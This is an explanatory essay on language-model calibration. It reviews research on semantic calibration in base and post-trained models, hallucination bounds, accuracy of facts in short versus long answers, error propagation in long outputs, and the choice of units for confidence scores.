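A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The three strings have different probabilities but give the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues group such strings with a *collapsing function*, B, which takes a question and a response and returns a class representing the response's meaning. For trivia, they used another language model, which reduced each response to a core answer ("Seattle, Washington" becomes "Seattle") and then judged which core answers meant the same thing. For most of the maths questions, a program extracted the final number or expression.

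If 35 of 50 responses mean "Paris", ten "Rome" and five "Berlin", the model's confidence, measured by sampling agreement over these classes, is 35/50 = 0.70. The 50 samples estimate an exact quantity, the total probability of all strings z in class k given the question x:

π(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all z with B(x, z) = k

Let k* be the class with the highest probability and y the reference answer. The model is calibrated over classes of meaning if

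P(B(x, y) = k* | π(k*) = p) = p, for every p that occurs.

This is the ordinary definition of calibration, applied only to the leading class. A model could meet it and still divide the other 30% badly between Rome and Berlin.

### Why pretraining might produce this calibration

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) that the model assigns to real text. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.70 on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Multiplying the probability of every wording of its leading answer by 0.643, then rescaling so that all probabilities add up to one, lowers its confidence to 0.60. This reduces the average loss on those questions by

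0.6 · ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023.

The model can make this gain without new knowledge about France, by lowering its confidence in its leading answer whenever that confidence is 0.70. The argument is that a model trained to reduce this loss should already have made such an easy improvement. The gain shrinks roughly with the square of the miscalibration, so a gap of 0.01 would offer only about a hundredth as much, and training puts little pressure on the model to remove the last small errors.

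Nakkiran and colleagues turn the first part of this argument into a theorem. They consider every rule of the form "when the confidence is v, multiply the probability of all strings in the leading class by e^τ(v), then rescale", where τ(v) lies between −1 and 1. A model is *locally loss-optimal* for these rules if none of them lowers its loss. They prove that this is equivalent to perfect calibration over the classes, for any model, collapsing function and distribution of questions. In the proof, the slope of the loss at the start of an adjustment is zero for every rule exactly when confidence matches accuracy at each level. Because the loss is convex in the adjustment, a zero slope there means that no larger adjustment lowers the loss either. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues had already proved a similar equivalence, without the classes of meaning, in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield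 Calibration?* (2023).

The next part is harder, because a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change the probabilities of tokens that come before the answer is complete. A second theorem gives the factor by which it must multiply the probability of each possible next token before rescaling:

1 + (e^τ − 1) · g

g is the probability that the response will fall in the leading class if that token comes next. With e^τ = 0.643, "Paris" as the first word has g = 1 and a factor of 0.643, while "Rome" has g = 0 and a factor of 1. "The" could begin a sentence about either city, so its g might be 0.70, which gives a factor of 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" becomes less likely, "Rome" becomes more likely and "The" stays the same, so if the response starts with "The", the correction comes later in the sentence.

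To apply these factors, the model must be able to predict its own answers before it starts writing. It only has to predict how often it would output "Paris", not which answer is correct. Some steps of this argument are better supported than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Calibration over classes is equivalent to local loss optimality | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no loss reduction that the model could easily learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
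| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Conjectured, with a proof that a small circuit can compute them from those predictions |

The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training data, so it does not guarantee calibration on a set such as TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer with misconceptions.

### The experimental test

The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer in a word or a sentence. It does not predict calibration for models trained on preferences or rewards, because this training no longer minimises the loss in the theorem. It also does not predict calibration when a model reasons in writing, since the model may not be able to predict its answer until it has worked through the steps.

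Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, most with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems. They asked for a word or phrase or a full sentence, and on the maths problems they also asked for written reasoning followed by an answer. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and each model answered every question 50 times.

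Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies of option-letter probabilities found that larger base models were better calibrated, so a multiple-choice test could rank base models differently from a test of freely worded answers.

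The table shows results for two Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level problems. The error is a smoothed version of the ECE.

| Model | Word or number | Sentence | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

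The base models fit the theory closely. The post-trained models' errors of about 0.95 are suspiciously large, since a model can only reach that error by giving nearly the same answer every time and almost always being wrong. Qwen models sometimes began to reason when the prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers filtered out these responses by counting the characters before the first line break. Fragments of reasoning that passed this filter may account for part of the error. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the post-trained versions had smaller errors than the base versions, so post-training doesn't worsen calibration in every setting.

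The base models that reasoned in writing were underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the other 20 are spread over many wrong ones, the confidence is 0.60, but the most common answer is correct. When this happens on most questions, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is much lower. Post-trained models were more often overconfident, though on the easier maths set, GSM8K, they too were underconfident when they reasoned.

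These findings seem to conflict with those of Müller and colleagues, who found that agreement between final answers was well calibrated in post-trained models that reasoned at length. But their tasks were different. For multiple-choice questions, they asked for a separate verdict on each option, so wrong responses couldn't scatter over many values. One of their summary measures was the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even if every confidence value is 0.1 too low. Whether written reasoning harms calibration probably depends on the task and on how the tester groups the answers.

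#### Three relatives of Mistral-7B

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related models, which helps to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The first was the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, released in 2023. The second was trained further on example responses, using the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The third was the second model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. They found that the DPO model was clearly miscalibrated and that the other two were better calibrated.

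The chat format might also cause miscalibration, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in that format. But Nakkiran and colleagues used a chat format for both post-trained relatives of Mistral, and the one trained only on example responses remained fairly well calibrated, so the format alone can't explain the DPO model's result. This comparison covers only one family of small models, however, and the DPO version had also had the most training.

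#### Can the model predict its own answers?

The theory suggests a test that needs no correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues added a LoRA adapter, a small trainable component, to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. They trained it on GSM8K questions to produce the model's final answers immediately, in the same proportions as in the model's 50 responses. When those responses included written reasoning, the adapter had to predict the final answers without it. They then compared the adapter's remaining prediction error with the original model's calibration error.

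Models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. But the comparison had only 15 points (five models in three answer styles), and most of the high-error points came from written reasoning. The correlation could therefore reflect some other difference between reasoning and direct answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter model is better evidence, because its answers were hard to predict and it was poorly calibrated even when it answered in a sentence.

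### What a claim in a biography would require

All these experiments score one answer per question. A biography of Michio Sugeno contains many claims, and a tester would need a separate collapsing function for each. For the claim that Sugeno received the Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the function could sort whole biographies by whether they give 2010, another year or no year for the award.

Suppose 30% of a model's drafts of a biography give a year for an award, and 70% of these give 2010. The claim that the award was given in 2010 then appears in 21% of all drafts. In the theory, this 21% should match the share of comparable human-written biographies that contain the claim, not the probability that it is true. With a short question, the distinction doesn't matter, because the reference always answers it. In a biography, even a perfectly calibrated model should give a low probability to a true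 fact that most writers leave out.

When the model gives a year, its confidence in 2010 is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The general form of the equivalence theorem can cover this number too, using rules that move probability from 2010 to other years without changing how often a year appears. But learning these rules reduces the loss by less. If the correct value is 0.60, the reduction is 0.30 × 0.023, or about 0.007 per biography. If only one draft in a hundred gives a year, the reduction is about 0.0002. Pretraining may easily miss gains this small, especially for obscure facts.

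The model would also need to predict, before writing the first word, how likely the finished biography is to give 2010. That depends on whether the text will mention awards at all and on what the preceding sentences will say. The results for written reasoning suggest that calibration can fail when a model can't make this kind of prediction. But the answer to a maths problem depends on the steps before it, while a model that has memorised the year of an award may give the same year however the biography begins. Its confidence in the year could then be calibrated even though it can't predict whether it will mention the award.

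The requirement is easier to meet once the text reads "He received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in". The request and the unfinished biography then serve as a prompt, and the year is a short answer. A base model should be calibrated here if the preceding text resembles its training data. But the model wrote the biography itself, possibly with mistakes, so the text may not resemble that data.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied a related problem in base models with up to 72 billion parameters. In one test, they gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and let it continue. They compared the model's entropy, its average uncertainty about its own next token, with its loss on the human-written continuation. The two should match in a calibrated model, but entropy rose as the models wrote more, while the loss on human text stayed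 flat or fell slightly. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported this drift in GPT-2 and an older type of network.

Larger models were only slightly better. For the newer model families, the trend on Wikipedia text implies that a model ten times the size has about a quarter less of this error. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, but it made the models worse at predicting human text and left the largest ones with too little entropy. These results show that a base model that is calibrated on human-written text can be miscalibrated on text it wrote itself. Because entropy measures uncertainty about words rather than facts, the results don't show that later claims in a biography are less reliable.

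Cao and colleagues proved that a correction without this trade-off is possible in principle. It adjusts the probability of each possible next token according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be after it, so it also depends on predicting unwritten text. They consider it impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every possible token.

A reader of a biography usually sees one draft, which may give a year that appears in only a few of the other drafts. The theory's guarantee doesn't cover such minority answers. Its predictions also don't cover chat models, even on short questions, because developers often train these models on rewards or preferences and many of them reason before they answer.

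### Calibrated models can still make many errors

Suppose a base model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its answers evenly over 365 dates. Its confidence of 1/365 in each date is perfectly calibrated, but almost every biography it writes of that person will contain the wrong birthday. A reader could detect the uncertainty only by comparing many drafts.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a more general result about such errors. They use a different definition of calibration, which concerns how often a model generates facts, not how often its answers to questions are correct. Among the statements that a model generates with probability z, the average probability in real text must also be z. Under their assumptions, the following bound holds with high probability:

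share of false statements ≥ share of training facts that occur exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

The reasoning starts from an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of the facts in the training data occur only once, about 20% of the facts in new text from the same source won't be in the training data. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements that aren't in the training data. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more false ones are possible, so almost all of that 20% will be false.

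The proof assumes error-free training data, at most one fact per document and no prompts. It applies to arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. The bound gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic or in facts that appear many times in the training data, so a model is more likely to get a minor official's birthday wrong than Einstein's.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". For birthdays, each question has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of a model's 100 million training examples are birthdays that occur only once, the paper's bound implies an error rate of at least about 18% for a perfectly calibrated base model.

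Not every language model has to make such errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated in their sense, because its output doesn't match the distribution of real text. A stated confidence of 1.0 would still be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense on the questions it answers. A model can therefore make accurate claims and give trustworthy confidence scores without contradicting the theorem.

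Giving up calibration is also not enough to prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that gives a probability above zero to statements outside its training data will also produce false statements with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated.

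## Accuracy on the same fact asked alone and in a long answer

Confidence that is well calibrated for isolated questions becomes too high if the model gets the same facts wrong more often in a longer text. A model might be right about 80% of award years when someone asks for them one at a time, and give each a confidence of 0.8. If only 70% of those years are right in its biographies, the same 0.8 is 10 percentage points too high, although it was correct for the short questions. In general, for a confidence c,

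c − accuracy in the long answer = (c − accuracy alone) + (accuracy alone − accuracy in the long answer)

A closed-format test measures only the difference between confidence (c) and accuracy on facts asked alone. To measure how accuracy changes in a long answer, a tester has to ask for the same facts both ways.

### Five facts, asked separately and together

ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, did this with a benchmark called SLAQ. It covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely viewed ones. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions from the article and one long question that asks for all five facts. For the Punic Wars, the short questions ask when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the renowned Carthaginian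 general was and what Hannibal crossed Italy with. The long question lists the same points in the same order. The researchers checked the questions by hand and put them to 16 open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers.

Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in each format. All but the two smallest did better when asked about each fact alone. For almost every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of the facts, including cases where the model gave two different wrong dates.

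Chance alone would produce 50% agreement for a model that gets half the facts right in each format, and 63% for one that gets a quarter right. On the other hand, grading errors create false disagreement. Gemini's grades matched a human's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the facts in long ones. If its errors were independent, its grades would differ between formats on about 12% of facts even for a model whose correctness never changed. Up to half of the observed disagreement could therefore come from grading errors.

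ul Islam and colleagues put most weight on a signed score, the share of facts that a model got right twice minus the share it got wrong twice. It was negative for every model, from −0.01 to −0.51, and they conclude that the models mostly fail consistently. But this score always equals the sum of the two accuracies minus one. A negative value means only that the accuracies add up to less than 100%, so it contains no information about consistency that the accuracies don't already give.

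The researchers also looked for a cause in four small Qwen models, using 240 facts. They switched off parts of each model one at a time to find the ones that mattered most for an answer. The parts that mattered in the two formats overlapped somewhat more when the model was right in both than when it was right in only one (0.316 against 0.272 on one measure of overlap). A classifier using six such measures told these two cases apart with about 76% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The classifier needs both answers as input, so it can't replace a test of the long format.

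#### Position in the answer

Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily with the order of the request, from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the load of handling several requests at once, but part of the drop could be because the later questions were harder. They had o3-mini write all five questions in a single pass through the article, and it may well have started with the basic facts and moved on to details. They don't report shuffling the questions or comparing accuracy by position when the questions were asked alone.

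The average accuracies suggest that later questions were harder. If all five were equally hard when asked alone, a model that averaged 45% on isolated questions would have to do better on the first fact inside the long answer than on the same fact by itself. That is possible, since the long question contains hints (mentioning a Carthaginian general reveals one of the two powers), but it seems simpler to assume that the later questions were harder.

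Two features of the test also lower accuracy in the long format, even when the model knows the facts. The grader counts an omitted fact as wrong, so some of the decline may come from models that left out the fourth or fifth point. An omission leaves the answer incomplete, but it isn't a false claim and has no confidence score. The short and long questions can also be worded differently. The last short question about the Punic Wars names Hannibal, while the long version asks what "he" crossed Italy with, so a model that picks the wrong general may also get this fact wrong.

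The difference between position and difficulty matters to anyone who reuses confidence from isolated questions. The table applies such confidence to many five-fact answers, using SLAQ's accuracies for the first and last positions and linear interpolation for the middle three. In both case A and case B, the model is perfectly calibrated on the isolated questions and gets 45% of them right on average. Asked alone, the five questions are equally hard in case A and get harder from first to last in case B.

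| Position of the fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the long answer | 51% | 46% | 41% | 35% | 30% |
| Case A: confidence from the isolated question | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Case A: overconfidence, in points | −6 | −1 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Case B: confidence from the isolated question | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Case B: overconfidence, in points | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

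The ECE in the long answers is about 0.04 in both cases, so a tester can't use it to tell them apart. Subtracting 0.04 from every score almost removes the error in case B. In case A, it leaves the first fact about 11 points underconfident and the last about 11 points overconfident, so the correction would have to depend on the fact's position.

#### Runs of right and wrong answers

Right and wrong answers came in runs. Accuracy was 45% after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one. It rose to 57% after four right answers in a row and fell to 24% after three wrong ones. Ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum, in which errors lead to more errors.

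Differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 60% of the facts right on familiar topics and 20% on obscure ones, with equal numbers of each, and its answers don't affect one another. Its accuracy would be 50% after one right answer and 60% after four in a row, compared with 33% after one wrong answer and 24% after three in a row. Accuracy changes because the earlier answers indicate how familiar the topic is. These figures are very close to the observed ones. SLAQ deliberately mixes popular and obscure pages, so its runs are weak evidence that one error causes the next.

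### Paired questions from Wikidata

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, also paired short and long questions, and told the models to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. They wrote about 4,000 long questions and more than 20,000 short ones about 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases from the database Wikidata. For one long question, the model has to write a paragraph on the film *V for Vendetta* that covers its duration, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Each of these points also has its own short question with a reference answer. GPT-4o sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and uncertain.

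The ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates are out of date. Accuracy in the table excludes facts about which the model expressed doubt. The last two columns show how often a model expressed doubt about facts it didn't know.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy in long answer | Doubt about unknown facts, alone | Doubt about unknown facts, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 75.3% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
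| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 76.9% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 78.6% | 73.7% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 75.2% | 70.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 72.9% | 66.3% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 68.9% | 63.2% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 63.3% | 58.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 58.8% | 52.7% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 47.8% | 48.7% | 4.1% | 4.0% |

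Nine of the ten models were less accurate in the long answers, and the average drop was about 5 percentage points. If a model's confidence matched its accuracy on the isolated questions and stayed the same in the long answers, a drop of this size would make it overconfident by about 5 points. As in SLAQ, missing facts count as incorrect under the grading instructions, so omissions may account for part of the drop.

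Claude's drop of 11 points is the largest, but it may not be reliable. Yang and colleagues' other figures imply that 87% of the facts counted as known for Claude in the short-question results and 75% in the long-answer results. Their definition should give the same share in both. For GPT-4, both shares are 85%, which makes its drop of 7 points better evidence.

Yang and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer at least once in five attempts at the short question. GPT-4 got 95.1% of its known facts right when each was asked alone and 87.2% right in long answers. This comparison favours the short format, because the researchers used it to decide which facts were known. A fact the model could recall only while writing about the whole film would count as unknown.

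Even when explicitly told to express doubt, none of the ten models did so for more than 6% of the facts they didn't know in either format, and eight did so less often in long answers. The doubt they did express was often misplaced. For example, only 13.8% of the facts that GPT-4 marked as uncertain in long answers were ones it didn't know. Training two of the smaller models to express doubt made them do so much more often, but without such training, readers could learn almost nothing from the absence of "I'm not sure" in a sentence.

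### Whether earlier errors cause later ones

To find out whether a mistake makes later mistakes more likely, researchers have to change the earlier part of an answer and keep everything else the same. Amit and colleagues did this using SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), their benchmark of long tasks whose outputs can be checked exactly. Its six main tasks contain 54,797 separately checked items, and the researchers tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

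In the models' ordinary outputs, items near the start were right more often than items near the end. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. But weak models and hard tasks produce errors throughout, as obscure topics do in SLAQ. SALT also compares items strictly by position, so a model that skips one item can have every later item marked wrong.

#### Editing the start of an answer

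Amit and colleagues used the simplest task for this experiment, which is to replace each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G, and the reverse). The correct letter at each position depends only on the input, so editing earlier letters in the answer doesn't change it. The researchers took an answer a model had written, chose a target position, and either corrupted some of the correct letters before it or repaired some of the wrong ones. They then had the model generate the target letter again and compared it with the letter the same model produced at that position after its unedited text. The analysis covered 51,260 cases, of which 4,910 were unedited.

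Both kinds of edit had an effect, so earlier errors cause later ones in this task. Raising the share of correct letters in the whole preceding answer by 10 percentage points raised the chance of a correct next letter by about 4 points (a slope of 0.37), after adjustment for the last ten letters. The share among the last ten letters had a slope of 0.19 after adjustment for the whole answer. Amit and colleagues conclude that overall correctness matters about twice as much as recent correctness.

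By a rough calculation, a recent error does about six times as much harm as a distant one, although distant letters far outnumber recent ones. In an answer of 100 letters, one distant letter changes the overall share by 0.01, which is worth about 0.4 points. One of the last ten letters changes the overall share by the same amount and the recent share by 0.1, which together are worth about 2.3 points.

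Changes to the whole preceding text that added errors lowered the chance of a correct letter by 21 points on average, while changes that removed errors raised it by 8 points. These averages combine edits of different sizes, so they don't show how the effect of breaking a single letter compares with that of fixing one.

#### Length

Amit and colleagues estimated how accuracy changed with the length of the answer while statistically holding the correctness of the earlier letters fixed. They didn't vary length experimentally. The chance of a correct letter fell by 0.43, with 95% of this fall occurring within about the first 67 letters. Without the adjustment for earlier errors, the fall was 0.50 and levelled off at about the same point.

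Even when the preceding text was entirely correct, accuracy settled at a very low level, with the predicted chance of a correct letter dropping from 0.92 at the start to 0.23 at the greatest length. This drop is about as large as the difference at the start between an entirely correct and an entirely wrong text. Because other things may change with length, these figures describe an association, not an effect. The researchers treat length as a limited burden and earlier errors as the main driver, despite the size of the drop.

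Both results may also be larger for DNA than for biographical facts because the model has to keep its place in a long string of four repeating letters, which it doesn't have to do when giving the year of an award in a biography of Michio Sugeno. Losing its place leads to errors at every later position. Random wrong letters may make the model more likely to lose its place by removing clues about which part of the input it has reached.

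#### Models that reason before each step

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a different task. The model received a list of words, each with a number, and had to add one word's number to a running total each turn. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. They then replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors.

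When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Greater size therefore largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not the effect of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will tend to follow a text full of errors with another error.

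In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply didn't do worse after earlier mistakes, even when every earlier reply was wrong. This seems to conflict with SALT, where reasoning models did do worse. But SALT compared unedited outputs, so difficult tasks could have caused both the earlier and later mistakes. The Qwen3 models also reasoned afresh at each turn, without seeing their earlier reasoning. A model that reasons once and then writes a whole biography can't do that before each claim.

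### Errors in ordinary biographies

The effect appears much weaker in prose. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from about 100 to 500 words. They split each text into claims and checked these against Wikipedia and, where that failed, a Google search. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500.

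To test whether errors spread, the researchers changed facts in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and let the model write the rest. The share of supported claims in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%. In the remaining text, it was 90.8% after the original sentence and 91.2% after the altered one. This suggests that a single wrong date near the start of a biography has little influence on the other facts. It doesn't rule out an effect of many errors, because altering one sentence is a much smaller change than corrupting a large part of a DNA answer.

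In the unedited biographies, the correctness of one claim was also only weakly correlated with that of the next, at about 0.1, and the correlation was close to zero for claims further apart. Zhao and colleagues calculated this relative to each biography's average, which removes the difference between famous and obscure people that could explain the runs in SLAQ.

Length by itself had little effect either. When GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early life followed by 200 words on their career, the career section was about 92% accurate whether the first section had 100 words or 400. Asking for more text on one subject did lower accuracy. In two 400-word texts, one about early life and one about career, 86.0% of claims were supported, compared with 88.3% when each text covered both subjects. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it has learned well and adds less certain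 ones. Their automatic checks agreed with human judges on 89% of claims, so the differences are small compared with the grading error. All the results come from one model released in 2024.

If that explanation is right, the later claims in a biography are less accurate mainly because they are about harder facts, as in case B. The model would also get those facts wrong more often when asked about them alone, so a good confidence score would already be lower. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4o about the same facts separately, so their experiment can't confirm this. A tester could check it by turning the claims in a model's own biographies into short questions, including the obscure details that a ready-made quiz is likely to miss.

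## Choosing what a confidence score refers to

A short question has one answer, and both the confidence score and the grade refer to it. In a biography, a tester can attach a score to a token, a name or date, a claim, a sentence or the whole text, or can measure how well people forecast facts after reading it. The same biography can have a different calibration error for each of these units. A tester who changes the unit between the short questions and the biography may therefore mistake the effect of the unit for an effect of the format.

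The table compares the units. Its examples come from the sentence "He received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010" in a biography of Michio Sugeno.

| Unit | Can it be true or false? | Can a reader locate it? | Can a reader act on it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ("20") | No | Exactly | Rarely | Whether the doubt concerns the fact or the wording |
| Entity ("2010") | Only within a statement | Exactly | Yes, by looking it up | False relations between correct names and dates |
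| Claim (Sugeno received the award in 2010) | Yes | Usually, though its words may come from several sentences | Yes, by checking, correcting or deleting it | Importance, omissions, conflicts between claims |
| Sentence | Yes, but it may be partly true | Exactly | Yes, after finding the faulty part | Which of its claims is wrong |
| Whole answer | Only as "everything here is true"; otherwise by degree | Yes, but not the errors in it | Yes, by using, discarding or regenerating it | Where the errors are |
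| Reader's forecast | Yes, once the true answer is known | No, it is in the reader's mind | Yes, by deciding on the basis of it | Errors that no question touches |

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a biography contains ten claims. Five have a confidence of 0.9, and three of them are true. The other five have a confidence of 0.5, and four of them are true.

| Confidence | Claims | True claims | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
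|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 60% | +0.30 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 80% | −0.30 |
| 0.7 on average | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0 |

Judged as a whole, the answer looks perfectly calibrated because its mean confidence of 0.7 matches the share of true claims, but the claim-level ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. The two errors have opposite signs, so they cancel in the whole-answer figure, whereas the ECE averages their absolute values.

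The scores also rank the claims badly, with an AUROC of 0.38. A reader who trusts the claims at 0.9 and checks the five at 0.5 will find one of the three errors. If thousands of biographies had the same proportions, the whole-answer error would still be zero.

Confidence can also be calibrated over all claims but not within individual biographies. For example, a model might assign 0.7 to every claim, with half the claims about famous people and half about obscure people. If 90% of the claims about famous people and 50% of those about obscure people are true, the ECE over all claims is zero. But mean confidence is 20 points too low for a typical biography of a famous person and 20 points too high for a typical biography of an obscure person.

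### The chance that every claim is true

Someone who wants to publish a biography unedited may need to know whether it contains any errors. If it makes twenty independent claims, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.95, the probability that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A tester who compared 0.95 with the share of such biographies that had no errors would find a gap of 59 percentage points, even though the confidence in each claim was calibrated.

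Claims about one person are rarely independent, because a model that confuses two people with the same name can get many facts wrong at once. In each row of the next table, 95% of claims are true and the average biography contains one false claim.

| How the errors are distributed | Probability that all twenty claims are true |
|---|---|
| Every biography contains exactly one error | 0 |
| All claims are independent | 0.36 |
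| Accuracy is 99% in half of the biographies and 91% in the rest, with independent errors in each | 0.48 |
| 4% of biographies are entirely false, and errors in the rest are independent | 0.78 |
| The claims in a biography are either all true or all false | 0.95 |

Calibrated claim scores therefore give the expected number of errors, but the probability of a flawless text could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.95. Zhao and colleagues found a weak correlation between neighbouring claims, but that correlation leaves out differences between people, which alone raise the probability of a flawless text from 0.36 to 0.48 in the table.

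### The case for claims and for entities

Fact-checkers usually work with claims, because a claim can be true or false by itself and a reader can correct it without rewriting the rest of the text. A claim is also the closest match to a quiz answer. "Sugeno received the award in 2010" corresponds to the question "In what year did Sugeno receive the award?", so a confidence of 0.8 means the same thing in both formats. The main drawback is that a person or, more often, another language model has to extract the claims from the text and replace words such as "he" and "there" with what they refer to.

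Scoring each entity (a name, date or number) suits a system that flags doubtful text as the model writes it. Software can mark "2010" as soon as it appears, whereas a claim may be incomplete until the end of the sentence. But entity scores could miss the error in "Sugeno established the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010", because the true sentence has the same entities and differs only in saying that he "received" the award.

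Sentences are easy to mark, but they often combine several claims. If a sentence makes three independent claims, each with a confidence of 0.9, the chance that the whole sentence is true is about 0.73. A reader who sees only this number doesn't know which claim to check.

### Degrees of correctness

When an answer can be partly correct, a confidence score of 70% can mean either a 70% chance that the answer is entirely correct or certainty that it is 70% correct. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out this ambiguity and replaces the single score with a probability for each level of correctness. If a model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the levels 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the answer's expected correctness is 0.82 and the model's confidence that it is entirely correct is 0.3.

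To measure calibration, they calculate an ECE for the probabilities assigned to each level s, then weight these errors by how often answers reach that level:

ECE-M = Σₛ P(correctness = s) · ECE(s)

Huang and colleagues obtained the probabilities in two ways. A model either graded its own answer several times on a scale such as 0 to 5, or wrote further answers, which they compared with the first. They tested five models, including Llama 2 (70B) and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the scores are now out of date. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, comparing answers did better, with an average ECE-M of 0.183 against 0.290 for self-grading (lower is better). On news summaries, self-grading did much better, with 0.152 against 0.645.

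An uninformative score can still do well on ECE-M. One baseline put most of its probability on the lowest level of correctness, yet its ECE-M on ASQA was 0.282, slightly better than self-grading. Its correlation with actual correctness was 0.007. ECE-M treats the levels as unrelated categories, so for an answer graded 0.8, a prediction of 0.6 scores no better than 0. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the correlation between expected and actual correctness.

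The phrase "80% correct" is also ambiguous. GPT-4 graded the answers in three of the four tasks, and such grades can reflect relevance and coherence as well as factual accuracy. An answer graded 0.8 might contain four true claims out of five, or only true claims but a poor explanation.

Whole-answer scores are still useful for decisions about the whole answer. In one application, Llama 2 (13B) answered a question only if it was confident enough of reaching a chosen level of correctness, and otherwise GPT-4 answered. The only decision was which model should answer, so there was no need to know which sentence was weak. Comparing answers usually gave the best results in this application.

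### Readers' forecasts

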